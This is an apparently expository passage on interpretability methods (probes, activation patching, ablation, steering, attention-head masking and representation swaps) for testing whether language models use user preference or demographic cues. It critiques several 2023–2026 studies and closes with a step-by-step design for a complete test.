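Suppose a hidden state is *x* + *sg*. The direction *g* separates the two preference groups, *s* is 1 for Kemal and −1 for Tom, and *x* contains everything else. A later component that reads the hidden state along a direction *r* receives

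*r* · (*x* + *sg*) = *r* · *x* + *s*(*r* · *g*)

If *r* is at right angles to *g*, the last term is zero, so the preference doesn't change what this component receives. A probe could still find *g* and sort the two users correctly. If the same holds for every later component, the preference is decodable but has no effect on the answer.

Training can lead a model to encode information that it doesn't use in its answer. A language model learns by predicting the next token in many texts, including what users write in conversations. A user's age helps with those predictions, so the model may represent it even when it makes no difference to the number of litres. Information may also go unused because of its position in the text. Kemal's preference could be decodable at the tokens of an earlier remark, but it can't affect the answer unless attention carries it to the tokens from which the model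 generates the answer.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, report what looks like a real case of a model using group information when it answers. They took 427 requests that people had made to chatbots for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each request, one with more and one with fewer of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I". In a further experiment, they added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name.

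Requests whose style had more women-associated features received less formal replies for all three kinds of document, and these replies were often easier to read. The gender of the name did not significantly affect how complex the replies were or how often they contained features such as hedges. Yet linear probes could decode both cues from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a peak accuracy of 0.988 for style and 0.717 for the name's gender. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the name's gender without routing it to the output.

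That conclusion may combine results from two different models. The paper attributes its results to GPT-4 unless it states otherwise, so the finding that names had no effect appears to come from GPT-4, while the probe results come from a small Llama model. The 0.717 figure is also hard to interpret. There were only 20 names, so a program with a list of them would be right nearly every time. The probes read an average over all tokens, which gives a single name little weight. This may explain their lower accuracy better than any weakness in how the model represents names.

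### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. To test whether the state at layer 15 affects the answers Tom and Kemal get, a researcher runs Kemal's prompt and saves the last token's hidden state at that layer. The researcher then runs Tom's prompt twice, once normally and once with Kemal's saved state in place of Tom's, and lets the remaining layers run. If the patch moves the next-token probabilities towards those in Kemal's run, the copied state contains something that can produce the difference between the two answers.

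Yan and colleagues used patching to find the layers where cues about a user affect film recommendations. They patched states from a conversation with cues into a matched neutral one and gave each layer a score:

score = 1 − JSD(patched, cued) / JSD(neutral, cued)

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. If the neutral run differs from the cued run by 0.20 and the patch reduces this to 0.05, the score is 0.75. (They also added a small constant to the denominator and limited the score to between 0 and 1.)

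High scores are less informative in late layers. In the last layer, the model calculates the next token from the last token's state alone, so copying that state reproduces the cued run whatever the cue was. A high score in an early or middle layer is more informative because it shows that the last token's state already contains most of what produces the difference.

It also matters what the researcher compares the patched output with. Van Koevering and Field patched Llama's states between the two styles of request but measured only how far the output moved from the original, so a patch that garbled the output would score as highly as one that transferred the style. The divergence was about 6.4 to 6.6 in the first eight layers. If the paper uses natural logarithms, a value of 6.5 means that a token's probabilities in the two runs typically differed by a factor of about 665. Their simple comparison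 of replies to the two versions of each request is better evidence that style affects the output.

Copying a whole hidden state transfers every difference between two prompts, including topic and message length. A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing prompts that differ only in the preference, such as the earlier records in which Tom and Kemal each chose four As and four Bs. The alternative is to copy only the component along one direction *v*:

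new state = *h*_Tom + (*v* · *h*_Kemal − *v* · *h*_Tom)*v*

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such partial patches can mislead. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Kemal and −1 for Tom, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 for both users, although a positive value would make the answer longer. The preference therefore has no effect in normal use. If the researcher patches along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, Tom's state changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and his answer becomes longer. This happens because the patch activates a normally inactive pathway, but it looks as if the model used Kemal's preference. Makelov and colleagues also found such effects in language models.

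In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Researchers can still check a partial patch by comparing it with a full one. In the example, copying Kemal's whole state gives (1, 0) and Tom's answer stays short, so an effect that appears with the partial patch and disappears with the full one is a warning sign. The method for finding the direction also matters. The difference between Kemal's state and Tom's is (2, 0), which lies entirely along the unused coordinate, so a patch in that direction would correctly have no effect. A search for the direction with the largest effect could find the diagonal instead.

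### From cues to recommendations

After choosing layers by patching, Yan and colleagues tested whether larger changes in the hidden states went with larger changes in recommendations. They used GPT-4o to write matched pairs of five-turn conversations. In the cued version, each user turn contained one hint about the user, such as a food or a hobby, without naming a demographic group. The neutral version replaced the hints with neutral remarks and kept the same topics in the assistant's turns. Both versions ended with the same request for five films.

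The study covered nine kinds of cue. Three suggested that the user was Black, Asian or White, two suggested a man or a woman, and four suggested an age group, from child to older adult. Each kind had 50 matched pairs, which Yan and colleagues ran through Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. For each pair, they measured the size of the contrast between the last token's hidden states:

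size = ‖*h*(cued) − *h*(neutral)‖ / ‖*h*(question alone)‖

Dividing by the length of the bare question's hidden state makes layers with different scales comparable. The result was averaged over the ten layers with the highest patching scores.

One measure of the change in recommendations compared embeddings of the films' plot summaries. The other was the change in the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the cued group. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 80 percent of 90 films, with 93 percent agreement for race and only 63 percent for age.

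Recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and cue. A significant shift on either measure counted, with no correction for the number of tests, so chance alone might produce four or five such results. Black and child cues had an effect in all five models, and White cues had no effect in any. The table shows how strongly the size of the contrast correlated with the change in recommendations across the 50 pairs.

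| Cue | Correlation with change in plots | Correlation with change in share of associated films |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Child | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| White | 0.34 at most | 0.18 in the one model with enough changes to measure |

The highest correlation, 0.87, was for Asian cues and plots in Llama-3-8B. In that case, the size of the contrast accounted for about 76 percent of the variation in how much the plots changed. The relationship also held, though less consistently, for books and articles, which Yan and colleagues tested only in Llama-3-8B. With female cues, the correlation with the share of associated items was 0.66 for films and −0.10 for articles.

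The correlations for White cues could be weak even if the model represents the user's race, because if a cue barely changes the recommendations, there is little variation for any internal measure to predict.

The strong correlations don't show what information the contrast contains. After a conversation about Kwanzaa, a model might recommend films about Black families because it has represented the user as Black, or because it has continued the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations, and they don't claim that the models infer who the user is. The difference in wording between the cued and neutral conversations could serve as a baseline. If it predicted the change in recommendations just as well, measuring the hidden states would have added little.

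### Two kinds of cue in one conversation

Real users give several cues at once, so Yan and colleagues also wrote conversations with two cues from each of two categories, such as race and gender. They compared these with versions that kept the cues from only one category. With both categories present, the plots changed 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the changes from each category alone, a pattern they call sub-additive.

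Part of this shortfall could come from the measurement, because summing the single-category changes counts the general effect of altering a conversation twice. Suppose any alteration to a conversation changes the plots by 0.10 and each category of cue adds another 0.10. Two single-category conversations then produce changes of 0.20 each, for a sum of 0.40. The conversation that combines both categories produces a change of only 0.30, which is 25 percent less, although the effects of the cues add up exactly.

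A second test avoids this by adding back the neutral result. For the share of films associated with a category, it calculates

combined − first cue alone − second cue alone + neutral

The average for the first category in each pair was −0.0007, very close to exact addition. None of the 90 comparisons for the first category was significant, and three of the 90 for the second category were. The sub-additive result therefore depends on how the researchers measure the change.

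The effect of one cue sometimes depended on another. In Llama-3-8B, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of race-associated films by 0.26 when the user also gave female cues, but by only 0.10 with male cues. Only 12 of the 405 tests found a significant interaction.

The hidden states of the combined conversations were partly a mixture of those from the single-category versions. For each conversation, Yan and colleagues looked for the weights *a* and *b* that best fit

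combined contrast ≈ *a* × first contrast + *b* × second contrast

With both single contrasts, the error averaged 35 percent of the length of the combined contrast, compared with 56 percent with only the better of the two. The error rose to about 90 percent with the pair of contrasts from another conversation that had the same kinds of cue, so most of what a cue changed was specific to the conversation. This is a reason for caution about clusters, because users who give different hints of the same identity may share only a small part of the resulting change in their hidden states.

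### Removing a direction

*Direction ablation* deletes one component of the hidden state during generation. If the answer then loses the difference between groups, the model needed that component to produce it. Yan and colleagues averaged the contrasts for race, gender or age over conversations to get one direction for each. They subtracted the part that overlapped with the other category in the conversation, scaled the result to a length of 1, and applied this edit at a few layers:

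*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*v* · *h*)*v*

Setting *α* = 1 removes the component along *v*. Setting *α* = 5 reverses the component and makes it four times as large, which is closer to pushing the model in the opposite direction than to removing information.

The table shows the change in the share of films associated with the targeted category. The last column uses whichever strength gave the largest reduction.

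| Model | Categories in the conversation | Target | Exact removal | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | −0.059 | −0.130 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −0.019 | −0.092 |
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | −0.009 | −0.169 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −0.017 | −0.030 |

Only the two Qwen3-8B results were significant for exact removal. The largest reduction, 0.169, is about 0.8 films in a list of five, and exact removal in the same case changed almost nothing. Yan and colleagues chose the best strength on the same conversations they used to report the result, which probably makes the last column too favourable.

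The share of targeted films fell significantly in seven of 18 cases at the best strength. The cases covered three models, three pairs of categories and two targets per pair. In three of the seven, the share of films in the other category stayed the same. For example, removing the gender direction in Mistral-7B left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, the shares of race-associated and age-associated films fell together, so removing the direction for one category also affected the other.

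On the plot measure, the edit was up to 9.2 times as effective in Qwen3-8B as a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics, though both values were small (0.055 and 0.006). In Mistral-7B, the prompt sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. In Llama-3-8B, however, the prompt reduced the share of associated films more than the edit did for four of the six targets. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by at most 0.6 percentage points with exact removal and 2.8 points at the highest strength.

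Any edit disturbs the model, so researchers compare its effect with that of editing a random direction. Simply deleting a random direction is a weak control, because in a space with 4,096 coordinates it contains on average only 1/4,096 of a hidden state's squared length, and deleting it changes very little. Yan and colleagues therefore also used random edits that changed each hidden state by the same amount as the real one. With exact removal in Qwen3-8B's conversations about race and age, the real edit changed the plots by 0.079 and the random one by 0.015. The share of race-associated films fell by 0.060 with the real edit and rose by 0.009 with the random one. This is good evidence that the direction itself mattered. At the highest strength, random edits also changed the plots noticeably, so some of the larger effects on plots come from disturbing the model.

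The model may use the group information even if removing a direction has no effect, because other directions can also contain it. Yan and colleagues removed one averaged direction, although most of each contrast was specific to its conversation. They also didn't test whether a probe could still recover the user's group after the edit.

### Adding a direction

*Steering*, the method of the dashboard study, adds a direction instead of deleting one:

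*h*′ = *h* + *cv*

A researcher could add the direction that leads from Tom's group to Kemal's and check whether Tom's answer gains a calculation.

If adding the direction changes Tom's answer, the direction can affect what the model writes, but the model may never use it that way on its own. Most chat models can write a longer answer on request, so they probably have directions that affect length. Adding one to Tom's hidden states would lengthen his answer even if the model encoded nothing about either user's preferences. Removing the direction from Kemal's run tests more directly whether the model uses it, because his calculation should disappear if the model relied on that direction to produce it.

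The amount added also matters. If Tom's and Kemal's hidden states are 2 apart along *v*, adding 2 moves Tom's to Kemal's position along *v*. Adding 20 moves it far beyond anything that either user's prompt produces, and the model's behaviour there may have little to do with how it normally answers.

Van Koevering and Field steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the direction from their style probe. Steering towards women-associated features produced more hedging, as they expected, but it worked only within a narrow range of strengths, outside which the text became incoherent. They conclude that the style direction is entangled with features the model needs for coherent writing. In such a case, a random edit of the same size and steering with a direction for an unrelated trait are both important controls, because they show how much of the change any comparable edit would cause.

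### Disabling attention heads

Each attention layer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and draw different information from earlier tokens. A researcher can disable a head by masking its output, then measure how much worse the model predicts what a particular user would write. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to look for a small set of heads responsible for personalization.

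Their experiments used LaMP prompts that included a profile of the user. For each head, they calculated a *preference contribution score*:

score = average of [*L*(head masked) − *L*(all heads active)]

*L* is the average negative log probability per token that the model gives to the user's real text. A positive score means masking the head made this text less likely. Preference heads are the heads with the highest scores.

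A head can score high without helping with preferences specifically. Suppose masking a head raises *L* from 2.0 to 2.3 when the prompt contains the user's profile, giving the head a score of 0.3. If masking it also raises *L* from 2.4 to 2.7 without the profile, the profile lowers *L* by 0.4 whether the head is active or not. The head then helps the model write headlines or grammatical sentences in general, and contributes nothing to personalization. Subtracting the effect of masking the head without the profile would correct for this. Subtracting the effect with another user's profile would be stricter, because it would also cancel the scores of heads that only copy the format of a profile.

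Most pairs of users had almost no high-scoring heads in common. This is some evidence against the worry about general language skills, because heads that support grammar should help with everyone's text. But noise could produce the same pattern. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, and two random sets of 20 would share only about 0.4 heads on average. If each user's scores come from few examples, the top 20 could differ between users even when the same heads matter for all of them. Splitting one user's examples in half and comparing the top 20 heads from each half would show how reliable the scores are.

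To use the heads, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared the model's scores for each possible next token, called logits, with and without them and amplified the difference:

new logits = full logits + *γ*(full logits − logits without the heads)

If a token has a logit of 3 in the full model and 2 without the heads, and *γ* is 1, its new logit is 4. They also grouped users with similar profile texts and found separate heads for each group. These groups reflect what users wrote, so the method doesn't test whether the model uses the same heads for people who want similar answers.

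The results varied by task. On film tagging with Qwen2-7B, the method reached an accuracy of 0.390, compared with 0.241 for the best of three other methods that modify decoding. On scholarly titles, it had the lowest word overlap with the real titles in all three models tested. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report that random heads performed consistently worse than the selected ones, but give no figures. Random heads are also a weak control, since many may do little for any task. A fairer comparison would use heads that matter as much as the selected ones for predicting text without a profile.

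### Swapping one user's representation for another's

Replacing Tom's representation with another user's controls for problems that random edits can't, because the replacement has the same format and typical size as Tom's own and comes from someone's actual history. If Tom's representation helps him more than other people's do, the benefit must depend on something that distinguishes him from them.

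Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, ran this test on trained user embeddings. In their method, a small network converts a few of a user's past interactions into a vector *z* with 16 numbers. The vector scales 16 directions of change in the model's weights, which all users share:

weight change = *B* diag(*z*) *A*

They kept the test questions fixed, replaced each user's vector *z* with the vectors of five other users in turn, and averaged the results. They also tried the average vector of the training users and a separately trained adapter with no user vector. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HiCUPID, a benchmark of personalized conversations, with eight past interactions per user. Word overlap is measured against a reference answer for that user.

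| Representation | Word overlap | Content-personalization score |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 0.416 | 6.24 |
| Other users' | 0.308 | 5.42 |
| Average user's | 0.385 | 5.63 |
| Shared adapter, no user vector | 0.371 | 5.38 |
| No adaptation | 0.161 | 3.57 |

The user's own vector gave the best results on both measures. Swapping in another user's vector hurt results more when the vectors came from more interactions. Word overlap after a swap was 0.337 with one interaction and fell to 0.308 with eight, while the result for the user's own vector did not change. This would make sense if the vectors became more specific to each user as the network received more of that user's history.

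Most of the improvement over the unadapted model did not depend on who the user was. The average vector produced 88 percent of the gain in word overlap and 77 percent of the gain in the personalization score. Setting *z* to zero switches off the whole adaptation, so a researcher who compared only zero with the user's own vector would have attributed the entire gain to knowledge of the individual.

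The encoder and the shared weight changes were trained together for personalization, so the result shows only that the adapted model uses the vectors. An ordinary chat model may not infer the same information from a prompt. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to swap hidden states, as in activation patching.

A swap can also distinguish individual identity from a preference group if the researcher knows which users want similar answers. Replacing Tom's representation with Ruth's should barely change how much working his answer shows, since both want only the number of litres. Replacing it with Kemal's should add the calculation. If both swaps made Tom's answer equally worse, the representations would be specific to individuals and wouldn't reflect the preference Tom and Ruth share. Chen, Zhu and colleagues drew the other users at random, so we can't tell from their average whether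 some swaps were harmless.

### Whether the new answer is the one the user wants

A controlled intervention can reliably change an answer without matching the user's preference. Yan and colleagues measured whether films matched group stereotypes, but no user had said which films they wanted to see. They note that some changes may be welcome, such as films suitable for a child, and that removing the age direction could remove these along with the stereotypes.

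The same problem affects style. Van Koevering and Field found that wording such as "maybe we could draft an email together" led to less formal replies, even though someone who writes this has not asked for a less formal email. This shows that the model responds to how people write, which may work against what they want.

Human judges can help, but they are guessing someone else's preferences and may not share the user's view. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues showed annotators a user's profile and two headlines for each of 100 articles, and asked which headline fitted the profile better. Their method won 40 comparisons and a rival method won 34. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time in 74 decided comparisons.

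Tom and Kemal's case involves a preference explicit enough to check in the answer itself. When the model is given Kemal's representation, its answer to Tom should include the calculation and still give the right number of litres. A longer answer with a paragraph about choosing colours would also be a change, but not the one Kemal wanted.

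## What does a complete test look like?

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, September 2026) covers most of the steps from plotting a model's users to testing its behaviour. The model is a recommender that reads a written profile of each user and predicts how that user would rate a film. The profiles formed clear groups, but the groups were unrelated to the users' favourite genres. Neither rewriting a profile nor steering the hidden states detectably made the model favour films of the matching genre.

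### The model and its plot

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender designed so that people can read and correct the information it uses about them. Llama 2 or Mistral condenses a user's past reviews into a profile of at most 200 tokens. A second language model, fine-tuned on real ratings, then uses the profile and a film's title to predict a rating from 1 to 5.

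The plotted hidden states almost certainly come from GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, not from Llama 2, which only wrote the profiles. Mamie and van den Bergh's code uses GPT-2 as the default rating model, and the layer they read, transformer.ln_f, is the final normalization layer in GPT-2's code.

They averaged this layer's states over all the tokens in a user's prompt to get one vector per user. A GPT-2 model of this kind normally computes its rating from the last token's state alone, and no attention step follows the final layer to move information between tokens. Nearly all the states in the average therefore can't affect the rating.

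They plotted the vectors with UMAP, using cosine distance, 10 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.05, and sorted them into 10 clusters with k-means. Using so few neighbours and such a low min_dist favours a plot with distinct groups. The labels on the plot are the profile words that stood out in each group, which makes the groups look like types of film fan, although some words would stand out in any ten groups of texts.

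### Groups that did not match tastes

Mamie and van den Bergh labelled 1,500 users by the dominant genre in their review histories (795 romance, 530 crime and 175 action) to check the clusters against people's tastes. The adjusted Rand index between clusters and genres was 0.0008, and the normalized mutual information was 0.0038.

Ten clusters can't match three genres perfectly. Even if k-means had split the romance fans into five clusters, the crime fans into four, and put all the action fans in the last one, the adjusted index would be only about 0.27. The observed index of 0.0008 is practically zero even on that scale. Random clusters of equal size would give a mutual information score of about 0.004, so the observed score is what chance alone produces. Romance fans made up 46 to 59 percent of every cluster, compared with 53 percent of all users.

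A linear probe predicted the genre with an accuracy of 0.449, compared with 0.406 for a probe trained on shuffled labels and 0.530 for always answering "romance". The improvement over shuffled labels suggests that the hidden states contain a trace of genre. But a probe that is less accurate than a constant answer has probably overfitted, so its low accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states contain no more than a trace. The study also didn't check whether genre can be predicted from the wording of the profiles, so the profiles themselves may not reveal it.

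Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that the profiles cluster by wording. This is plausible, but the clusters' mismatch with genre doesn't establish it. A direct test would be to cluster the profiles by word counts and compare the result with the hidden-state clusters.

They also measured how strongly the predicted rating responded to each word in the profiles. Genre words had about half the influence of other words. The most influential word was "widescreen", and no genre word was in the top 20. Eleven of those 20 words were also in the top 20 for a copy of the model with random weights. A list of influential words is therefore poor evidence of what the model learned about taste.

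### Profiles that changed ratings but not genres

To find out whether the profile affects predictions at all, Mamie and van den Bergh had the model rate 24 items under each of 25 real profiles. They then split each predicted rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + profile effect + item effect + interaction

Suppose the model predicts 4.5 stars for a romance and 4.0 for a crime film with Ruth's profile, and 4.0 and 3.5 with Kemal's. Profile and film both affect the predicted rating, but the model recommends the romance first to both users. If it instead predicted 3.5 for the romance and 4.0 for the crime film with Kemal's profile, it would recommend the crime film to him first. The interaction term would capture this difference in ranking, which profile and film effects alone can't produce.

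| Input | Item | Profile | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and title | 48.3 percent | 47.6 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Profile, title and description | 35.5 percent | 48.5 percent | 16.1 percent |

The profile accounts for about half the variance, but mostly by raising or lowering all of a user's ratings together.

The next test used three short invented profiles. The first described a fan of romantic comedies, the second added a taste for action scenes and thrillers, and the third described a fan of crime and mystery. The model rated 110 films from each of three genres under every profile. The table shows changes from the romance profile. A negative change in rank means a move towards the top of the 330 films.

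| Films | Rating, action added | Rating, crime profile | Average rank, crime profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | +0.186 | +0.059 | 0.0 |
| Action | +0.195 | +0.066 | +3.9 |
| Crime | +0.204 | +0.086 | −3.9 |

Both edits raised the ratings of all three genres by similar amounts, and the differences between genres were not significant. A borderline result with 40 films per genre disappeared with 110 films per genre.

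The paper describes the rankings as unchanged, which is true only of the averages by genre. Its test statistics imply that individual films moved up or down with a standard deviation of about 60 places after the switch to the crime profile. They also give a 95 percent interval for how far crime films moved relative to romances, between about 20 places higher and 12 places lower, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

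Ramos and colleagues had reported that such edits work. They took 200 users whose profiles expressed no preference for a given feature, had Mistral write a liking for it into each profile, and ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without. In every sample, items with the feature took a larger share of the top ten after the edit. Both results may be right, because Ramos and colleagues edited many full profiles and looked only at the top ten, while Mamie and van den Bergh used three one-sentence profiles and averaged over the whole list. Neither study reports a placebo edit, such as adding a liking for an unrelated feature and checking whether the target items rise just as much.

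Mamie and van den Bergh also intervened on the hidden states by adding the difference between the average states for crime and romance at the profile's tokens in block 2, 6 or 9. A probe's estimated probability that the profile belonged to a crime fan rose from 0.064 to 1.000. But the average rating of crime films fell from 3.999 to 3.984, and that of romances fell by almost the same amount. The average rank of crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330.

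The reversal of the probe mainly confirms that the intervention reached the hidden states, because the added vector is the same difference that the probe reads. The small effect on behaviour is more informative. Even at eight times the natural gap between the two averages, steering changed ratings by about 0.015, while the written edits changed them by 0.07 to 0.2. The model's ratings clearly depend on the profile, but hardly at all on this direction.

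### Why the model had little reason to match tastes to films

These results would make sense if the model had never learned to personalize its rankings. To test this, Mamie and van den Bergh took 200 users and, for each one, mixed a film the user had liked with 99 the user had never reviewed. They then checked how high several systems ranked the liked film. A system scores 1 if it ranks the liked film first every time, and random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

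| System | Trained to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | Rank chosen items above others | 0.806 |
| Most popular items first | No training | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorization | Predict ratings | 0.547 |
| Profile model, titles | Predict ratings | 0.542 |
| Profile model, titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 0.510 |

They attribute the failure to the training objective. Every training example pairs a user with an item the user chose and reviewed, so the training data never pairs a user with an item they would avoid. The model can predict ratings well by learning that some users rate generously and some items are widely liked, without learning which users like which items. Standard evaluations don't expose this because they rank only items the user had already chosen.

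The researchers also replaced the profile with other people's reviews of the item, which left the model with no information about the user. Its ranking score on the usual test was 0.934, slightly higher than the 0.928 it reached with profiles, but its average rating error grew from 0.788 to 0.864 stars. This supports the explanation that the model mostly uses the profile to estimate how generously a user rates.

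Nobody has tested the diagnosis by retraining the same model to rank items. The systems in the table differ in more than their objectives, and popularity alone scores 0.697, so part of the top system's lead may have little to do with personal taste. Users' ratings of the films they chose also contain some information about taste, because a romance fan who tries a thriller may give it two stars. The objective therefore rewarded the model for matching tastes to films, but only weakly.

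Written profiles can steer a different kind of recommender. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B score films without fine-tuning, then added a sentence to the user's profile asking for more or less of a topic. They measured the probability that a film on the topic ranks above one that isn't. For genres, this probability rose by 0.110 after a request for more and fell by 0.065 after a request for less. This fits the idea that the problem lies in the training rather than the profiles, though Llama's size, about 65 times that of GPT-2, could also explain the difference.

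They also tried using an embedding model to rank films by how similar their descriptions were to the profile. With this method, asking for less of something raised the probability by 0.047 across all topics. Mentioning a topic brought the profile closer to films about it, even when the user wanted to avoid them. A pair of edits that mention the same topic with opposite wishes is therefore an easy way to tell whether a model is responding to wording or to preference.

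Mamie and van den Bergh's findings come from one fine-tuned recommender, and a general chat model might use a profile quite differently. Genre is also a crude measure of taste, because two romance fans may disagree about most romances, and the labels are based on what people reviewed, whether or not they enjoyed it.

### Crossing users with questions

A new study can avoid several of these problems by having every user ask the same questions in the same words. The users' prompts then differ only in their information about the user, such as a conversation history. Suppose topic adds a variance of 9 to one coordinate of the hidden state. If each user asks ten different questions, topic still adds 0.9 to the variance of the users' averages, but it adds nothing if everyone asks the same ten, because each average then contains the same topics.

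*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a partly crossed design of this kind. It runs 13 conditions on the same 3,298 questions and varies the user's profile and the preceding conversation independently. Some conditions use a profile with the wrong identity as a control.

With *u* for the user, *q* for the question and *w* for the wording of the user's history, each hidden state splits into

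*x*ᵤ_qw = *μ* + *a*ᵤ + *b*_q + *c*ᵤ_q + *e*ᵤ_qw

Here *a*ᵤ is what a user's states have in common across questions, *b*_q is the effect of the question, *c*ᵤ_q is specific to that user on that question, and *e*ᵤ_qw depends on how the history is worded.

Most research plots show only *a*ᵤ, the average for each user, but preferences may lie mainly in *c*ᵤ_q, the part specific to each user and question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed survey answers from about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, 61.2 percent of the remaining variance was stable over time. Of this, 6.4 percentage points reflected a person's general tendency to answer high or low, and 54.8 were specific to particular questions. Language models given a description of each person recovered about a tenth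 of the question-specific part. Hidden states may follow a similar pattern, so the analysis should keep the questions separate.

The crossed design also separates preference from writing style. Ruth wants a bare number about paint but a long answer about a medicine. Suppose Joan wants the reverse. A researcher can then compute

(*x*_Ruth,paint − *x*_Joan,paint) − (*x*_Ruth,medicine − *x*_Joan,medicine)

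The topic and everything that stays the same about each woman's history cancel out, leaving *c* plus noise. If this difference points the same way for many pairs of users whose preferences reverse, a stable difference in style can't explain it.

A linear classifier that counts words can't predict such reversals. It adds a score for the history to a score for the question, so if Ruth scores higher than Joan on paint, she also scores higher on medicine. The film recommender had the same limitation. A fair wording baseline should therefore also include pairs of words as inputs, with one word from the history and one from the question.

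Each history needs at least two wordings, or *c* and *e* can't be separated. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models independently rewrite consumer complaints in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and incomes. A decision model then assigned a remedy to each version under six orderings of the options. Effects of the writer's apparent identity that recurred in both models' rewrites accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation within a complaint. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, the particular paraphrase, the order of the options and noise. With only one rewriter, much of that variation could have been mistaken for an effect of identity. The study measured decisions rather than hidden states, but the same design works for both.

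*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) splits the variation in a balanced grid of prompts using only the distances *dᵢⱼ* between results:

*SS*_total = (1/*N*) Σᵢ<ⱼ *dᵢⱼ*²

share of a factor = 1 − *SS*_within / *SS*_total

*N* is the number of prompts. *SS*_within is the sum of the same formula's results for each group of prompts that share a value of the factor, such as all the prompts from one user. The paper applies this method to distributions of answers, but it works equally well with straight-line distances between hidden states.

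### The steps in order

1. Collect the preferences. Every user chooses between a short and a worked answer to every question, and does so again some weeks later. The repeat sets a limit on what any predictor can achieve. For example, if users have fixed preferences but each choice is wrong 10 percent of the time, their two choices agree 82 percent of the time, and a perfect predictor of the preference matches a single choice only 90 percent of the time.

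2. Write each user's history in several ways and fix the analysis. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue about the same groups of people and found that the conclusions changed with the cue, so the versions should include a natural conversation as well as an explicit profile. The researcher also chooses the layer, token and scaling in advance, and sets aside both users and questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out whole types of scenario, which is stricter than holding out random prompts.

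3. Test the behaviour first. The model's answers should suit each user better than one answer for everybody would, and better than answers based on someone else's history. Mamie and van den Bergh ran their equivalent of this test after the steering experiments, where it explained the earlier failures. As a positive control, some prompts should state the preference outright. Priest used edits to the facts of a complaint for this purpose, and his three systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to them than to style.

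4. Plant artificial differences in the hidden states and in the text, and record the smallest that the analysis detects.

5. Plot and cluster the hidden states. The researcher computes all scores from the full vectors, compares clusters with preferences question by question, and shuffles labels by user.

6. Train a probe and compare it with the wording baseline on new users and new questions. The test should include prompts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with 220 misleading requests, using probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, which is a clear pass.

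7. Intervene where the probe succeeded. The researcher swaps states between users who want the same answer and between users who want different ones, removes the preference direction, and compares both edits with random edits of the same size.

8. Show the original and changed answers to the users without saying which is which. Tom's answer with Kemal's state swapped in should suit Kemal better and Tom worse.

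If step 3 finds no personalization, the later steps can still establish separation or decodability. But a failed intervention is then only weak evidence against the chosen layer or direction, because there may have been no behaviour to change.

### What each pattern of results permits

Visible clusters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to use information about user groups. Final-layer states before the last token, which make up most of the states averaged in the film recommender, could form perfect preference groups without affecting the next token. A model can also use a direction with too little variance to appear on a plot. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compared the 128 directions of greatest variance in Mistral's hidden states with the 128 most closely related to its later processing, and found an overlap of only 4 percent.

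The table assumes that the researcher tested new users and that the planted differences were detectable. Each claim applies only to the model, questions and kind of user information in the study.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Groups on the plot, but no evidence of clusters in the full vectors | The projection produced groups |
| Clusters in the full vectors that do not match preferences | The hidden states group users by something else, such as wording or topic |
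| Clusters match preferences, but the wording baseline predicts them equally well | Separation and decodability |
| No clusters, but a probe beats the wording baseline | Added information |
| Clusters match preferences and a probe beats the baseline, but interventions at several layers change nothing | Added information, with no evidence of use (clusters without use) |
| Adding a direction changes the answer as intended, but removing it does not | The direction can control the answer, but the model may not normally rely on it |
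| No clusters, but swapping or removing the preference information changes the answer as the preference implies | Use (use without clusters) |
| Clusters match preferences, a probe beats the baseline, and swaps change the answer as the preference implies | All four claims: separation, decodability, added information and use |
| No clusters, no successful probe and no effect of interventions | Any difference is probably smaller than the smallest planted one, or in a form or place that the study did not test |
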